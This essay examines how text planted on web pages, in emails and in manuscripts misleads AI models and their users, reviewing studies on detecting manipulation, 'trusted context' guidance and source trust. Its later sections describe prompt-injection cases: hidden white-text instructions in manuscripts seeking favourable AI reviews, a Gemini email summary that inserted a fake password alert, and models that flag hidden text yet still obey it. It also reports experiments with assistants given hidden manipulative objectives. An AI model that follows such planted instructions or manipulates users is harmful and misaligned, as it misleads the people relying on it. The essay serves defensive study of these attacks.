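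People may also fail to notice that an assistant is steering them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that a writing assistant built to favour one side of a debate shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 233 participants discussed hypothetical financial or emotional decisions with an assistant. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some assistants were neutral, some had a hidden objective, and some had both a hidden objective and a list of psychological tactics.

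In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28 per cent (36 in the paper's abstract) with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42 per cent with the manipulative assistants and about 13 per cent with the neutral one. Depending on the group, 76 to 87 per cent of participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful.

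Few participants voiced suspicion. In the financial scenarios, 13 per cent of those with the simpler manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29 per cent of those whose assistant also used persuasion tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8 and 10 per cent. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives directly, so more people may have noticed. The extra tactics did not significantly increase harmful choices, so a manipulator may gain little from elaborate persuasion.

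Suspicion also helps only if the reader acts on it in a useful way. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people three kinds of task with an assistant designed to make errors. In one task, participants had 15 minutes to plan a trip to Copenhagen, with a search engine on the same screen. The assistant drew on 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city. Participants who kept more of the errors tended to paste whole paragraphs, often five or six times a minute, while those who kept fewer pasted less and edited what they pasted.

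In another task, some participants hesitated, questioned the assistant and then accepted its wrong answer. The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, so participants who asked it for reasons got more persuasion instead of an independent check. The study can't show how often people would accept such errors in ordinary use, because participants had a time limit and were told to use the assistant.

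### Opening the source

In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7 per cent said they sometimes verified chatbot answers, 3.9 per cent said they never did, and 1.4 per cent said they always did. Reviewing the sources the chatbot provided was among the most common methods.

Browsing records are less reassuring. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent. When a Google search page had an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits and an ordinary search result in 8 per cent. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent for pages without one.

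Both sets of figures can be right, since someone who checks once a month verifies answers "some of the time", and people may treat chatbots differently from search summaries. Pew's comparisons also don't prove that summaries reduce clicking, because Google shows summaries more often for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Pew collected the summaries in April, after the visits, and recorded at most three sources for each, so it may have missed some clicks.

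If readers click the cited links in manipulated answers as often as in any others, those links could expose a planted claim in only about one visit in a hundred, even if every click revealed it. Readers might click more often when an answer looks wrong, though, and many answers aren't worth checking.

A citation can reassure people who never open it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 4,927 American adults saw Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links raised trust on average, and invalid or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The links also encouraged some scrutiny, as participants who had them clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw an AI answer without links. But participants who trusted AI answers more spent less time evaluating them.

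Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that citations chosen at random also reassured readers. People who checked the citations reported less trust, perhaps because they found problems or because people who already distrusted an answer were more likely to check it.

### Judging the source

Readers can correct a wrong answer by opening a source that contradicts it. In one case from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT used the wrong size for a Go board when calculating how many grains of rice would go on the last square. A participant first accepted the answer, then checked the sources and corrected it.

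Participants in that study reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. In 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer. The 30 appear to include cases where ChatGPT was right, so 4 in 30 understates how often checking failed. When ChatGPT was wrong, participants who checked sources corrected the error 7 times and repeated it 4 times. The numbers are small, and people who checked may have been more careful in general.

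*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for a chatbot that analyses data. Incorrect claims seemed less accurate to readers when they came with citations that opened the underlying steps and results than when they came with program code or no explanation. The citations gave readers easy access to evidence that did not match the claim.

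Planted text removes that mismatch. If an assistant repeats an award that a promoter invented, a traveller who opens the cited page will find the award there, confirming the answer. The traveller must then ask who wrote the passage, who else could have edited it and what they stood to gain.

People have rules for judging sources. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, participants mentioned news organisations, government sites and academic papers as credible. One wanted three different places to support an answer, and another suggestion was at least ten good sources. These rules are sensible for catching a model's own mistakes, but an attacker can satisfy some of them by hacking a university site or publishing several pages that agree.

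### Warnings, labels and training

The easiest aid to provide is a notice that the assistant can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found the weakest and most mixed evidence for such warnings. In one trial they reviewed, medical students who saw the standard ChatGPT warning accepted ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as readily as those who did not. In another, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. A traveller who knows that assistants make mistakes may still have no reason to doubt the sentence about Hotel B.

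Stronger cues may reduce trust without improving judgement. Li and Aral highlighted passages according to the model's confidence, and trust fell even when some of the highlighting indicated high confidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 400-person experiment in which a disclaimer, highlighting and indirect answers each reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

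Confidence labels can also mislead readers. Warren and colleagues assigned high- and low-confidence labels to both right and wrong answers. Participants rated the answers labeled high-confidence 0.15 points higher for accuracy, almost exactly the difference that being correct made. If several planted pages made the same false claim, a label based on agreement between sources could make that claim more believable.

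More specific guidance seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which telling people where an AI system tends to fail improved their error detection in three domains. They call this evidence promising but limited, and leave open what kinds of training would help. Guidance of this kind would also have to cover planted text, which can appear even on subjects the model normally handles well.

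Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) report the largest benefit in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their interface, DISARM, labels manipulative messages during a conversation, highlights the wording involved and explains which hidden incentive it may serve. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw these disclosures shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78 per cent less than those who did not. Early interviews suggested that placement matters, because people used short tags under the messages but rarely consulted a detailed side panel.

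DISARM worked in a favourable setting. Every assistant was manipulative, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would reject good advice after a false alarm. The interface also checks for tactics such as flattery and false scarcity, but a planted claim about a hotel's rating may use no such tactics. A system would have to detect that claim before it could give a useful warning about it.

### Planted text and human readers

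None of these experiments planted text in a web page, had an assistant answer from that page, and then tested whether people noticed. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, also built the bias into the assistant, giving it hidden aims that included commercial influence. The table shows what each main study used instead of planted text.

| Study | Participants | What could mislead them |
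|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 5,151 | Wrong answers written for the experiment |
| Li and Aral | 4,927 | AI search answers, some with invalid links |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | 1,035 | An assistant with a hidden incentive |
| Smith and colleagues | 488 | An assistant with a hidden objective |
| Sabour and colleagues | 233 | An assistant with a hidden objective |
| Liu and colleagues | 77 | False details in the assistant's instructions |

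Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether readers notice answers manipulated by planted text, since they designed their errors to resemble several kinds of failure, including prompt injection. But their assistant was instructed to defend the errors, and a planted claim would not normally include such an instruction. Research on planted text, by contrast, lacks real readers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested real models in simulated environments where every person was fictional.

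The missing result is hard to predict. Sabour and colleagues' figures may overstate the effect of one planted sentence, because an assistant with a hidden objective can adapt its arguments over a whole conversation. But a planted sentence comes with a page that supports it, which may make it more convincing. A direct test could show people answers produced with and without the planted text, let them open the cited pages, and record suspicion, clicks and final choices separately.

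### A person in the loop

Planted text that can change only the words of an answer is harmless when the reader has independent knowledge or an easy way to check, because the reader still decides what to do. A resident of the city may know that builders are working beside Hotel B, and a passenger can compare an airline's number with the one on a ticket.

Sabour and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Across all three assistants, participants switched to harmful options in 49 per cent of financial cases and 32 per cent of emotional ones. The researchers suggest that people relied more on their own intuition in emotional matters, although the financial and emotional scenarios also differed in other ways.

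A quick check protects only the readers who do it. The physics answer in Warren and colleagues' experiment included its working, and anyone who remembered the formula could have corrected it in seconds.

The argument fails when people ask a model because they don't know the answer and have no practical way to check it. A visitor can't sleep in both hotels before choosing, and a patient may have no basis for judging a dose. Some users say they are most careful in these cases. One respondent in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions outside their own knowledge. But 49 per cent of respondents said that encountering invented answers had not changed their trust.

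Even cautious people do not reliably separate bad advice from good. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 people used AI models to assess ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using their ordinary resources. People who miss good advice may also miss some bad advice, but this protects them poorly. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, the neutral assistant moved people to the best option in 32 per cent of cases, and people who ignored assistants altogether would lose that benefit.

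A reader who could have checked an answer is not necessarily responsible for the error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

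## What "trusted context" means

Readers catch so few manipulated answers that it makes sense to keep planted text away from the model. Software companies, security organisations and government agencies advise putting only trusted context into prompts. They differ on what may go in, and most of them worry about stolen data or misused tools rather than users misled by the model's answers.

### The published advice

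OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers who use its research agents, has the plainest wording: "Only upload files you trust to your vector stores." A vector store is a searchable collection of documents. The guide also advises developers to connect an agent only to outside data servers that they operate or have audited. In its example of an attack, an agent reads a company's customer records and searches the web. A hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent include a customer's details in its next search, and the attacker collects them.

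For sensitive work, OpenAI suggests that the agent first research the public web, then read the private data in a second run with web search switched off. This protects the private data, but a false claim from the web still reaches the second run if the developer passes the findings on. The guide also has developers turn off human approval for searching and fetching on connected servers because these actions only read data, though an assistant can pick up a false claim just by reading it.

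Other sources use "trusted" to describe text whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI trains its models to distinguish "trusted from untrusted instructions". The software company Red Hat says prompt injection succeeds when a system treats outside content as "a trusted control input". Salesforce's *Design Security-Hardened Prompts* allows untrusted data in a prompt if the prompt states that the data must not override its instructions. A planted claim such as "Hotel B is the finest in the city" doesn't override any instruction, so an assistant could repeat it and still satisfy all three companies.

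In *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, lists manipulated outputs among the harms and advises developers to "accept data only from trusted and verified sources". But its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* recommends that they "separate and clearly denote untrusted content", which assumes that such content is already in the prompt. The two recommendations are compatible if the stricter one applies to a stored collection and the looser one to whatever the model reads as it works.

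OWASP's own example makes that distinction less clear. It is a CV with hidden text, as in David C's post, but this CV enters the stored collection before the model reads it. A recruiter can't verify applicants before accepting their CVs, so OWASP suggests using software that detects hidden text and checking every document before adding it to the collection.

Prompt injection again came first in the new edition of OWASP's list of risks, published in August (OWASP, 2026), despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking gave 75 per cent of the weight to a community vote and 25 per cent to incident data, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by the security training company HackerDNA. Misinformation, meaning wrong output that people find credible enough to act on, hardly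 registered in the vote but dominated the incident data. Practitioners may therefore underrate this harm, although the category also includes errors that nobody planted. The project's leaders, quoted in the same summary, urge developers to build systems in which "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model, but if an assistant only answers questions, the important part is the answer.

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also puts less weight on keeping text out, recommending fixed limits on what a system can do "rather than just attempting to prevent malicious content reaching the LLM". He endorses reducing a model's privileges to those of any party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger isn't allowed to use.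 He is concerned with misused tools and data breaches, but the rule could extend to answers. After reading Hotel B's page, an assistant could state only what Hotel B is entitled to state, which is that Hotel B calls itself the finest in the city.

An AI's text output can lead to real-world harm even without the use of tools. Alex Rivlin's credit card was charged after he called a number in an AI summary. Yet the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says in its guidance that access to tools turns prompt injection from "bad text output" into "real-world impact".

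### Trusted and trustworthy

A trusted source is one the system relies on, whether or not the source is trustworthy. A developer can make a website trusted by adding one line to a settings file, without changing anything about the website. Security engineers have long used the word this way, calling a component trusted if its failure can break the system's security. In this sense, each source added to a trusted list is another possible point of failure.

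A lesson for developers from the security company Snyk illustrates the difference with an invented investment assistant. The assistant's knowledge base takes in an article that recommends a stock for retirement portfolios. Alice invests her savings on the assistant's advice, the price rises briefly, and Eve, the attacker, sells her shares before it crashes. Snyk blames a system that "blindly trusted all data from its curated sources". Although the sources were curated, nobody checked their articles before the system stored them.

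"Source" is also too vague a word for deciding what to rely on. A developer can trust any of four things:

| Object of trust | What the developer relies on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Channel: the route by which text arrives | Nobody altered the text on the way | The wrong person put it in at the other end |
| Host: the site or server that holds it | The operator runs the site responsibly | Other people can write there too |
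| Author: the person or organisation that wrote it | The text really is theirs | They are mistaken, or gain from a false answer |
| Statement: one particular assertion | The assertion is true | It stops being true next month |

Most of the advice secures a channel or a host, but a traveller needs the statement itself to be true. An encrypted connection to Hotel B's website proves that the page came from the hotel's server unaltered, but the page could still contain a lie. OpenAI's audited servers are an example of securing the host. Its phrase "files you trust" could mean files from a colleague the developer trusts or files in which the developer has checked every line, and these offer very different protection. Checking every statement would solve the problem, but a developer who had done that would already have answered most of the users' questions.

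### The argument for the advice

Those who give the advice seldom spell out why it should work. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The developer can sort sources into trusted and untrusted in advance.
2. Text on a trusted host comes from the people who earned the trust.
3. Those people do not mislead on the question asked.
4. The assistant can do its task without the rest.

If all four hold, the developer can exclude everything else without losing anything that matters. The first three make the answers safe, and the fourth keeps them useful. For example, an assistant that never read guest reviews would be hard to mislead about hotels, but it would give users little help in choosing one.

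### Sorting sources in advance

NHIMG, an industry site about AI and machine identities, recommends classifying outside content by trust level before an assistant can read it. It suggests that public documentation, curated vendor portals and internally approved knowledge bases may be acceptable with monitoring. Each of these document types can include text from very different people. A software project's public documentation, for example, may be a manual written by its staff or a wiki that any visitor can edit.

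The open web also has too many sites to examine. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four services cited a fairly narrow set of sites repeatedly and a large number of others only rarely. A developer could review the frequently cited sites by hand, but would have to either trust the rest without review or leave them off the trusted list. Leaving them off would exclude many of the pages these services now use.

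A site's reputation may also be a less reliable guide to its newest pages than it once was. A detection tool classed about 16 per cent of the sources in the same study as AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that such text is not necessarily poor and that a detector can make mistakes. But a reputation earned by a site's reporters is weak evidence about pages they did not write.

Some sorting of sites seems possible on a large scale. When the Cornell Tech researchers checked OpenAI's Deep Research, it hardly ever cited pages that the public can write to. If this was deliberate, OpenAI has found a way to favour one kind of site over another without reading each page. Users can now do some of the sorting too. Since February 2026 they have been able to restrict the product's searches to trusted sites, according to the developer blog youngju.dev (2026). Unlike a developer writing a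 general list, a user knows what the question is, but may know little about who runs the sites. Both kinds of list need updating, because a trusted site may change owners within months.

### Who wrote the text on a trusted host

Suppose a newspaper is on the list of trusted sources because its travel reporters visit the hotels they review. A reader comments under one of their reviews that Hotel A has bedbugs. The review and the comment have the same web address, and a program that extracts the page's text may combine them. Someone promoting Hotel B can therefore open a free account and post a comment that benefits from the trust the reporters earned.

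A university's domain is an even stronger sign of authority, and many people can publish there. An outsider who finds an unprotected upload form or steals a student's password can upload a PDF that looks like a research report on hotel hygiene. The file would be on the university's domain, so it would pass a check of the host. The criminals behind the false airline helplines used hacked university sites similarly.

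Verifying the author would expose the forged PDF, but it doesn't help when a genuine author makes an unsupported claim. Felix Norton, who helps brands get recommended by AI systems, joked on LinkedIn that he was South Africa's leading expert in his field. He writes in the *Daily Maverick* that three days later, Google's AI Overviews was repeating the claim as fact and citing his post. LinkedIn is an established host, and the post was really his. This is his own account of one answer, and he sells services in this area, but it resembles Thomas Germain's test with the hot-dog ranking.

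Users can also add strangers' text to the context themselves. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, simulated a programmer who collects posts from the social network X, attaches them to a coding assistant and asks for software to analyse them. One post contained planted instructions, and the assistant wrote a hidden back door into the program. The programmer had every reason to trust the file because they had made it, but strangers had written every row. Unit 42 was concerned with malicious code, but a file of hotel reviews could mislead a market researcher in the same way. Unit 42 advises users to examine attached context, which is sensible for a page of text but impractical for 50,000 posts.

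The user's own message box is the most trusted channel, and the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found insert text into it. An assistant that relies on the channel to identify who wrote the text attributes the words of the company behind the button to the user. The rule "trust the user" is sensible, but it fails here because the user did not write the text.

Wikipedia is a harder case because its reputation doesn't belong to a fixed group of authors. People trust it because other editors correct false entries, usually quickly. But for about ten years, until 2022, it credited the electric toaster to Alan MacMasters, a nineteenth-century Scottish inventor whom students had made up as a joke. A system that trusted Wikipedia in 2018 would have been right about most articles, but it would have found nothing on the MacMasters page to distinguish it from the accurate ones. Editors are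 most likely to miss errors on subjects that few people know or care about, and an assistant is also least likely to find a page that disagrees on those subjects.

A developer can prevent some of these problems by trusting only parts of a host. The list could admit the newspaper's articles but not its comments, or the university library's repository but not students' personal pages. This works when the site keeps the two apart and the extraction software preserves the division. It would not have caught the toaster hoax, which was in the article itself.

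### The right source for a different question

Even when text comes from the source the developer intended, that source may be a poor one for the user's question. Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers from manufacturers' manuals. A customer asks whether washing machine A is quieter than washing machine B, and the search returns only A's manual, which lists A's noise level as 72 decibels and says ordinary machines reach 80. Both figures may be accurate, but B may run at 68. Although the manufacturer is the best source on how to clean A's filter, it is a poor source on whether to buy A because it benefits from the comparison it chose to print.

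Nobody attacked this assistant, and a promoter would hardly need to. Any company whose documents are in a trusted collection can write its next manual to influence the assistant's comparisons, using access that the shop gave it for a good reason.

The developer could fix this by recording what each source is trusted for, giving it source authority over some questions and not others. A's manual would be trusted on A's dimensions, cleaning and noise level, but not on comparisons. This conflicts with sorting sources in advance, because the right label depends on the question and the developer draws up the list before anyone has asked one. One label per source is enough if customers ask only about cleaning and error codes, since the developer can foresee nearly every question. But if customers may ask anything, the system has to judge a source's authority each time and can't rely on the list.

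People who intend to be truthful can also mislead users. OWASP notes that bad data can enter a collection unintentionally. It lists contradictions between combined sources as a separate risk, and these can arise even when every source is right. For example, if a shop merges its British and American manuals, its assistant may find two voltages for the same machine and give a customer the one for the wrong country.

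### Ten pages from one press release

A developer who doubts any single source might require several to agree. Agreement is good evidence when the sources reached their conclusions separately, but if they copied one another, ten pages may be little better evidence than one. Norton gives this warning about claims that marketers spread across many sites.

The difference is larger than intuition suggests. For each page, let r be the number of times likelier the page is to carry a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. If the pages are independent, these ratios multiply:

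odds after reading = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀

Suppose Hotel B claims to have won a national award, and we put the odds that this is true at 1 to 100 before reading anything. Ten reporters each make a rough check independently, so r is 3 for every page. The ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the odds become about 590 to 1 in favour of the claim.

Suppose instead that the hotel issued a press release and ten sites printed it without checking. The release multiplies the odds by 3, since hotels announce real awards more often than invented ones. The ten copies add no evidence, because the sites would have printed the release whether or not the hotel had won. The odds are then 3 to 100, a probability of about 3 per cent. If each site had a 5 per cent chance of catching a false claim and dropping it, the appearance of all ten copies would multiply the odds by a further 1 ÷ 0.95¹⁰, or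 about 1.7, and raise the probability to only about 5 per cent.

All ten sites could be reputable newspapers on the trusted list, each printing the release under its own name, so sorting sites by whether they are trusted would not reveal the common origin. The toaster hoax had the same effect. Newspapers and books repeated it, so anyone who checked Wikipedia against them would have found that they agreed.

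Some models appear to notice the crudest copying, as Gemini 3 Flash did in Chen and colleagues' tests. Promoters therefore gain from making copies look different, and a language model can reword a press release ten ways in a minute. To judge whether pages are independent, someone has to find out where the claim on each page came from. Pages that all repeat the same few facts were probably written without any reporting, but a photograph of the ceremony, or a quotation from the judges that is not in the release, suggests that a reporter did some work.

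### A hospital's own drug list

The advice works best when the collection is closed and the questions are narrow. Suppose a hospital's staff can ask an assistant about the hospital's drug list, which only its six pharmacists can edit. Doctors and nurses ask which drugs the hospital stocks, where it keeps them and who may prescribe them.

All four premises hold here. The developer has one source to sort. The people who write the entries are the same people whose work earned the trust. They have authority over the questions, because the hospital decides what it stocks and who may prescribe. The list contains everything the assistant needs.

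An outsider could publish a thousand false pages about a drug without changing any of the hospital system's answers, because the pages can't reach the model. It therefore doesn't matter how persuasive they are or how easily the model is misled. Few other measures against planted text can eliminate the risk from outsiders. Training a model to resist planted text, for example, lowers the rate at which attacks succeed, but a determined attacker can keep trying.

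A closed collection protects users only while the rest of the context is closed too. If a nurse pastes in a letter from another clinic, the letter's author has added text to the context. Outside text can also enter through a shared database. OWASP describes databases that serve several groups, where a search for one group can return another group's documents. A hospital that rents space in such a database has a closed collection only if its searches exclude other groups' documents.

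The hospital also still faces risks from insiders. One of the six pharmacists might favour a supplier and describe its product too generously. In describing OWASP's advice, the trade publication SC Media lists both malicious insiders and unverified outside sources as origins of poisoned data. An insider's text arrives through the right channel, on the right host and under a trusted name, so the usual checks can't distinguish it from honest work.

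Mistakes and stale entries are probably more common than malice. A pharmacist types the wrong ward, or the hospital stops stocking a drug and nobody updates the list. Closing the collection makes bad text much rarer, but it also makes the assistant more likely to repeat whatever bad text remains. A wrong entry can do more harm there than on the web, because no other page contradicts it. The developer also has good reason to instruct the model to answer only from the list, and in Jeripity Venkata's experiment an instruction of that kind made every model repeat the false sentence.

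On the other hand, errors are easier to find when six people wrote everything. The hospital can put a name and a review date on each entry, which nobody can do for the web. OWASP recommends regular audits of the collection and a tamper-proof log of what the system retrieves. The hospital could use such a log to trace a wrong answer to the entry behind it, correct the entry and identify other staff who received the same answer.

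A stolen account undermines some of this, because the record would show a pharmacist's name beside a change the pharmacist never made. The hospital could require a second pharmacist to approve every edit, which would stop a thief with one password and most insiders acting alone, and catch many typing errors. Both pharmacists could still miss a mistake they learned from the same outdated reference book.

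## When untrusted text cannot be left out

The hospital's assistant can manage without outside text. Whether other assistants can do so depends on what the text is for.

Some tasks are about a particular piece of untrusted text, and the assistant cannot do them if the developer excludes that text. A recruiter who asks for an assessment of a CV is asking about that document, and no other text can replace it. The same is true when someone wants a summary of an email, a review of a scientific manuscript or a fair hearing for a customer's complaint. When a traveller asks for the best hotel, however, the assistant uses web pages only as evidence. If the developer blocks one page, the assistant has less information but can still answer, and other pages may help.

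### Blocking eight public sites

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov simulated planting text on public pages and also tested the simplest defence, never reading such pages. They ran Co-STORM on their 176 questions with and without a blocklist of eight sites: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. A small language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth.

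| Average per question | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Grade (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM ran no extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so it worked from fewer sources. The average grade fell by only 0.04, or 1 per cent of the scale's range, although according to the paper's abstract, blocking degrades the reports.

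The researchers distrust the grade, arguing that it mainly reflects how well the underlying model writes up whatever material it has. They also argue that the diversity measure misses much of what sets forum posts apart, such as informal first-person accounts. Their objection is reasonable, since a grader reading a fluent report on brunch in Detroit can't tell that the locals' favourite restaurant is missing. But a measure that can't detect a loss can't show that one occurred, so the claim that the reports got worse rests more on argument than on the test. The questions came from topics where people rely on community advice, so they would be good for testing for damage with a better measure. For instance, people who had already cancelled an internet contract could judge which version of the report would have helped them.

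The list also removes Wikipedia's well-checked articles along with its hoaxes, and it lets through all publicly writable sites that aren't on it and hacked university pages like those in the airline scam.

How much an agent would lose through blocking probably varies by topic. STORM found 48 public pages that recurred across questions about cancelling an Xfinity contract, but only one for weight-loss supplements. Blocking would close the attacker's easiest route on cancellation questions, but it would also discard much of what the agent normally reads. It would remove little of the agent's reading on supplements and offer little protection there.

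### What commercial systems leave out

Some companies may already have made this choice. Zhang and colleagues found that public-content pages made up 0.4 per cent of the citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 12.1 per cent of those from Google's Gemini Deep Research. The gap is wider when counted per question, because Gemini also cited far more pages overall. Gemini cited about 3.5 public-content pages per question, while OpenAI's tool cited three across all 176 questions. Reddit supplied 58 per cent of Gemini's public-content citations and YouTube 32 per cent.

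*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split on a larger set of 11,000 real search queries. It compared GPT-4o-mini (using web search), Google's AI Overviews and ordinary Google results. The table gives the percentage of citations or results that came from each type of site.

| Type of site | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
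| Social media and forums | 0.1 | 8.5 | 13.4 |
| Encyclopedias and reference works | 27.3 | about 10 | about 10 |
| News | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The OpenAI model almost never cited a forum, but it cited Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, for 49 per cent of the queries. A system can therefore avoid social media and still depend heavily on text that the public writes. Deep Research seems to avoid both social media and Wikipedia, since the Cornell Tech researchers included Wikipedia among their eight sites, though their questions asked for advice more often than facts.

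Both studies show that a system can answer questions while citing almost no forum posts. Neither compared how useful the resulting answers were.

Including a forum in the context doesn't guarantee that its users' views reach the answer. Huang and colleagues also compared the AI summaries with their cited sources and found that the summaries underused social media and forums by up to 22 percentage points. Sources with a negative tone also got less space than their share of the cited material. A summary could therefore omit a guest's complaint about noise even when the search had retrieved it.

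### Experience, news and minority views

If an assistant reads only an internet provider's own page on how to cancel, its answer may be accurate but leave the user unprepared for what former customers can report, such as how long they waited on the telephone and what charge appeared afterwards. Excluding forums loses even more for the unapproved supplements in the WARP experiments, because there is little authoritative evidence about them and much of what remains may come from sellers.

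Established sources are also slow to cover new events. If builders start work beside Hotel B on Monday, a guest may mention it that evening, while a guidebook may not mention it until next year. Strangers' text is most valuable when established sources have nothing to offer, but this gap also helps an attacker, because a false claim, like Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, then has the least competition.

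A minority view may concern a fact that most people have no reason to notice. Suppose Hotel A advertises an accessible room, and one guest who uses a wheelchair writes that the bathroom door has a step. Hundreds of other guests could review the hotel honestly without mentioning it. A list of trusted travel publications would exclude the only page that warns the next wheelchair user about the step, and this loss would hardly change the grades in the blocking test.

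A developer can decide topic by topic whether to include forums, for example by excluding them from answers about drug doses and keeping them for answers about restaurants. An assistant that excludes forums should tell the user, so that anyone who wants community advice can read the threads directly and see the usernames and replies.

### When the text is the task

Untrusted text cannot be left out when the user hands the assistant a document and asks about it. The document's author often has the most to gain from the answer, as with a job applicant who wants an interview or a customer who wants a refund. A company could keep customers' complaints out of the context and decide from its own records, but it would then be deciding without considering what the customers said.

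In July 2025 Marco Figueroa, who managed bug bounties for generative AI at Mozilla, demonstrated the problem with an email that contained an instruction hidden in white, size-zero type. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini for a summary, it added a false warning that someone had compromised the recipient's Gmail password, with a telephone number to call. The sender's text therefore looked like an alert from Google's assistant. Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the method against real users. An assistant that summarised only messages from familiar senders would have blocked Figueroa's email, though an attacker could still take over a familiar sender's account. It also couldn't have summarised most messages from new customers, job applicants and members of the public.

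### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

The best-documented case comes from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's manuscripts before a journal or conference publishes them. Some reviewers now ask a language model to help write the assessment. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, contained instructions telling AI tools to assess them favourably. The authors had hidden these instructions in white or extremely small type. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science.

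For *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), Zhicheng Lin searched the site for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten told the model only to write a positive review, three told it only to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The remaining three gave an outline for the whole review, with lists of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The same searches on four other preprint sites found no such papers.

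The count of 18 is a minimum because Lin could find only instructions that were still in a public copy, and an author could add one to the version for reviewers and remove it before posting the paper. His search would also have missed instructions with unfamiliar wording. The count doesn't measure how many papers passed peer review because of hidden text, or even how many of the 18 reached a reviewer who used a model.

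### What hidden text does to a machine-written review

Experiments suggest that hidden instructions often work. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) made four versions of one urology paper, three of them with deliberate flaws, and had three small models review each version repeatedly. When the request was neutral, one hidden sentence of praise raised the rate of acceptance recommendations from zero to nearly 100 per cent in all three models. When the request encouraged strict criticism, two of the models still recommended acceptance every time. The third, GPT-4o mini, asked for minor revisions instead, though its scores still rose. In a brief test, Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for negative comments. The wording of the request may therefore matter, but Choi and colleagues' result makes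 it a poor safeguard.

In a larger study, *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four models to accept or reject each of 180 real manuscripts in cardiology and critical care. They then hid an instruction to make the opposite decision in each manuscript and asked again. In a third round, they told the models to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript. All figures in the table are percentages of manuscripts.

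| Model | Decision changed | Changed despite the warning | Hidden text reported after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 99.4 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8 | 85.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2 | 38.9 | 98.8 |

Overall, the hidden text changed 84.4 per cent of decisions without the warning and 76.8 per cent with it. DeepSeek reported the instruction in most manuscripts but still gave the instructed decision in nearly all of them, so a model that detects planted text may still follow it.

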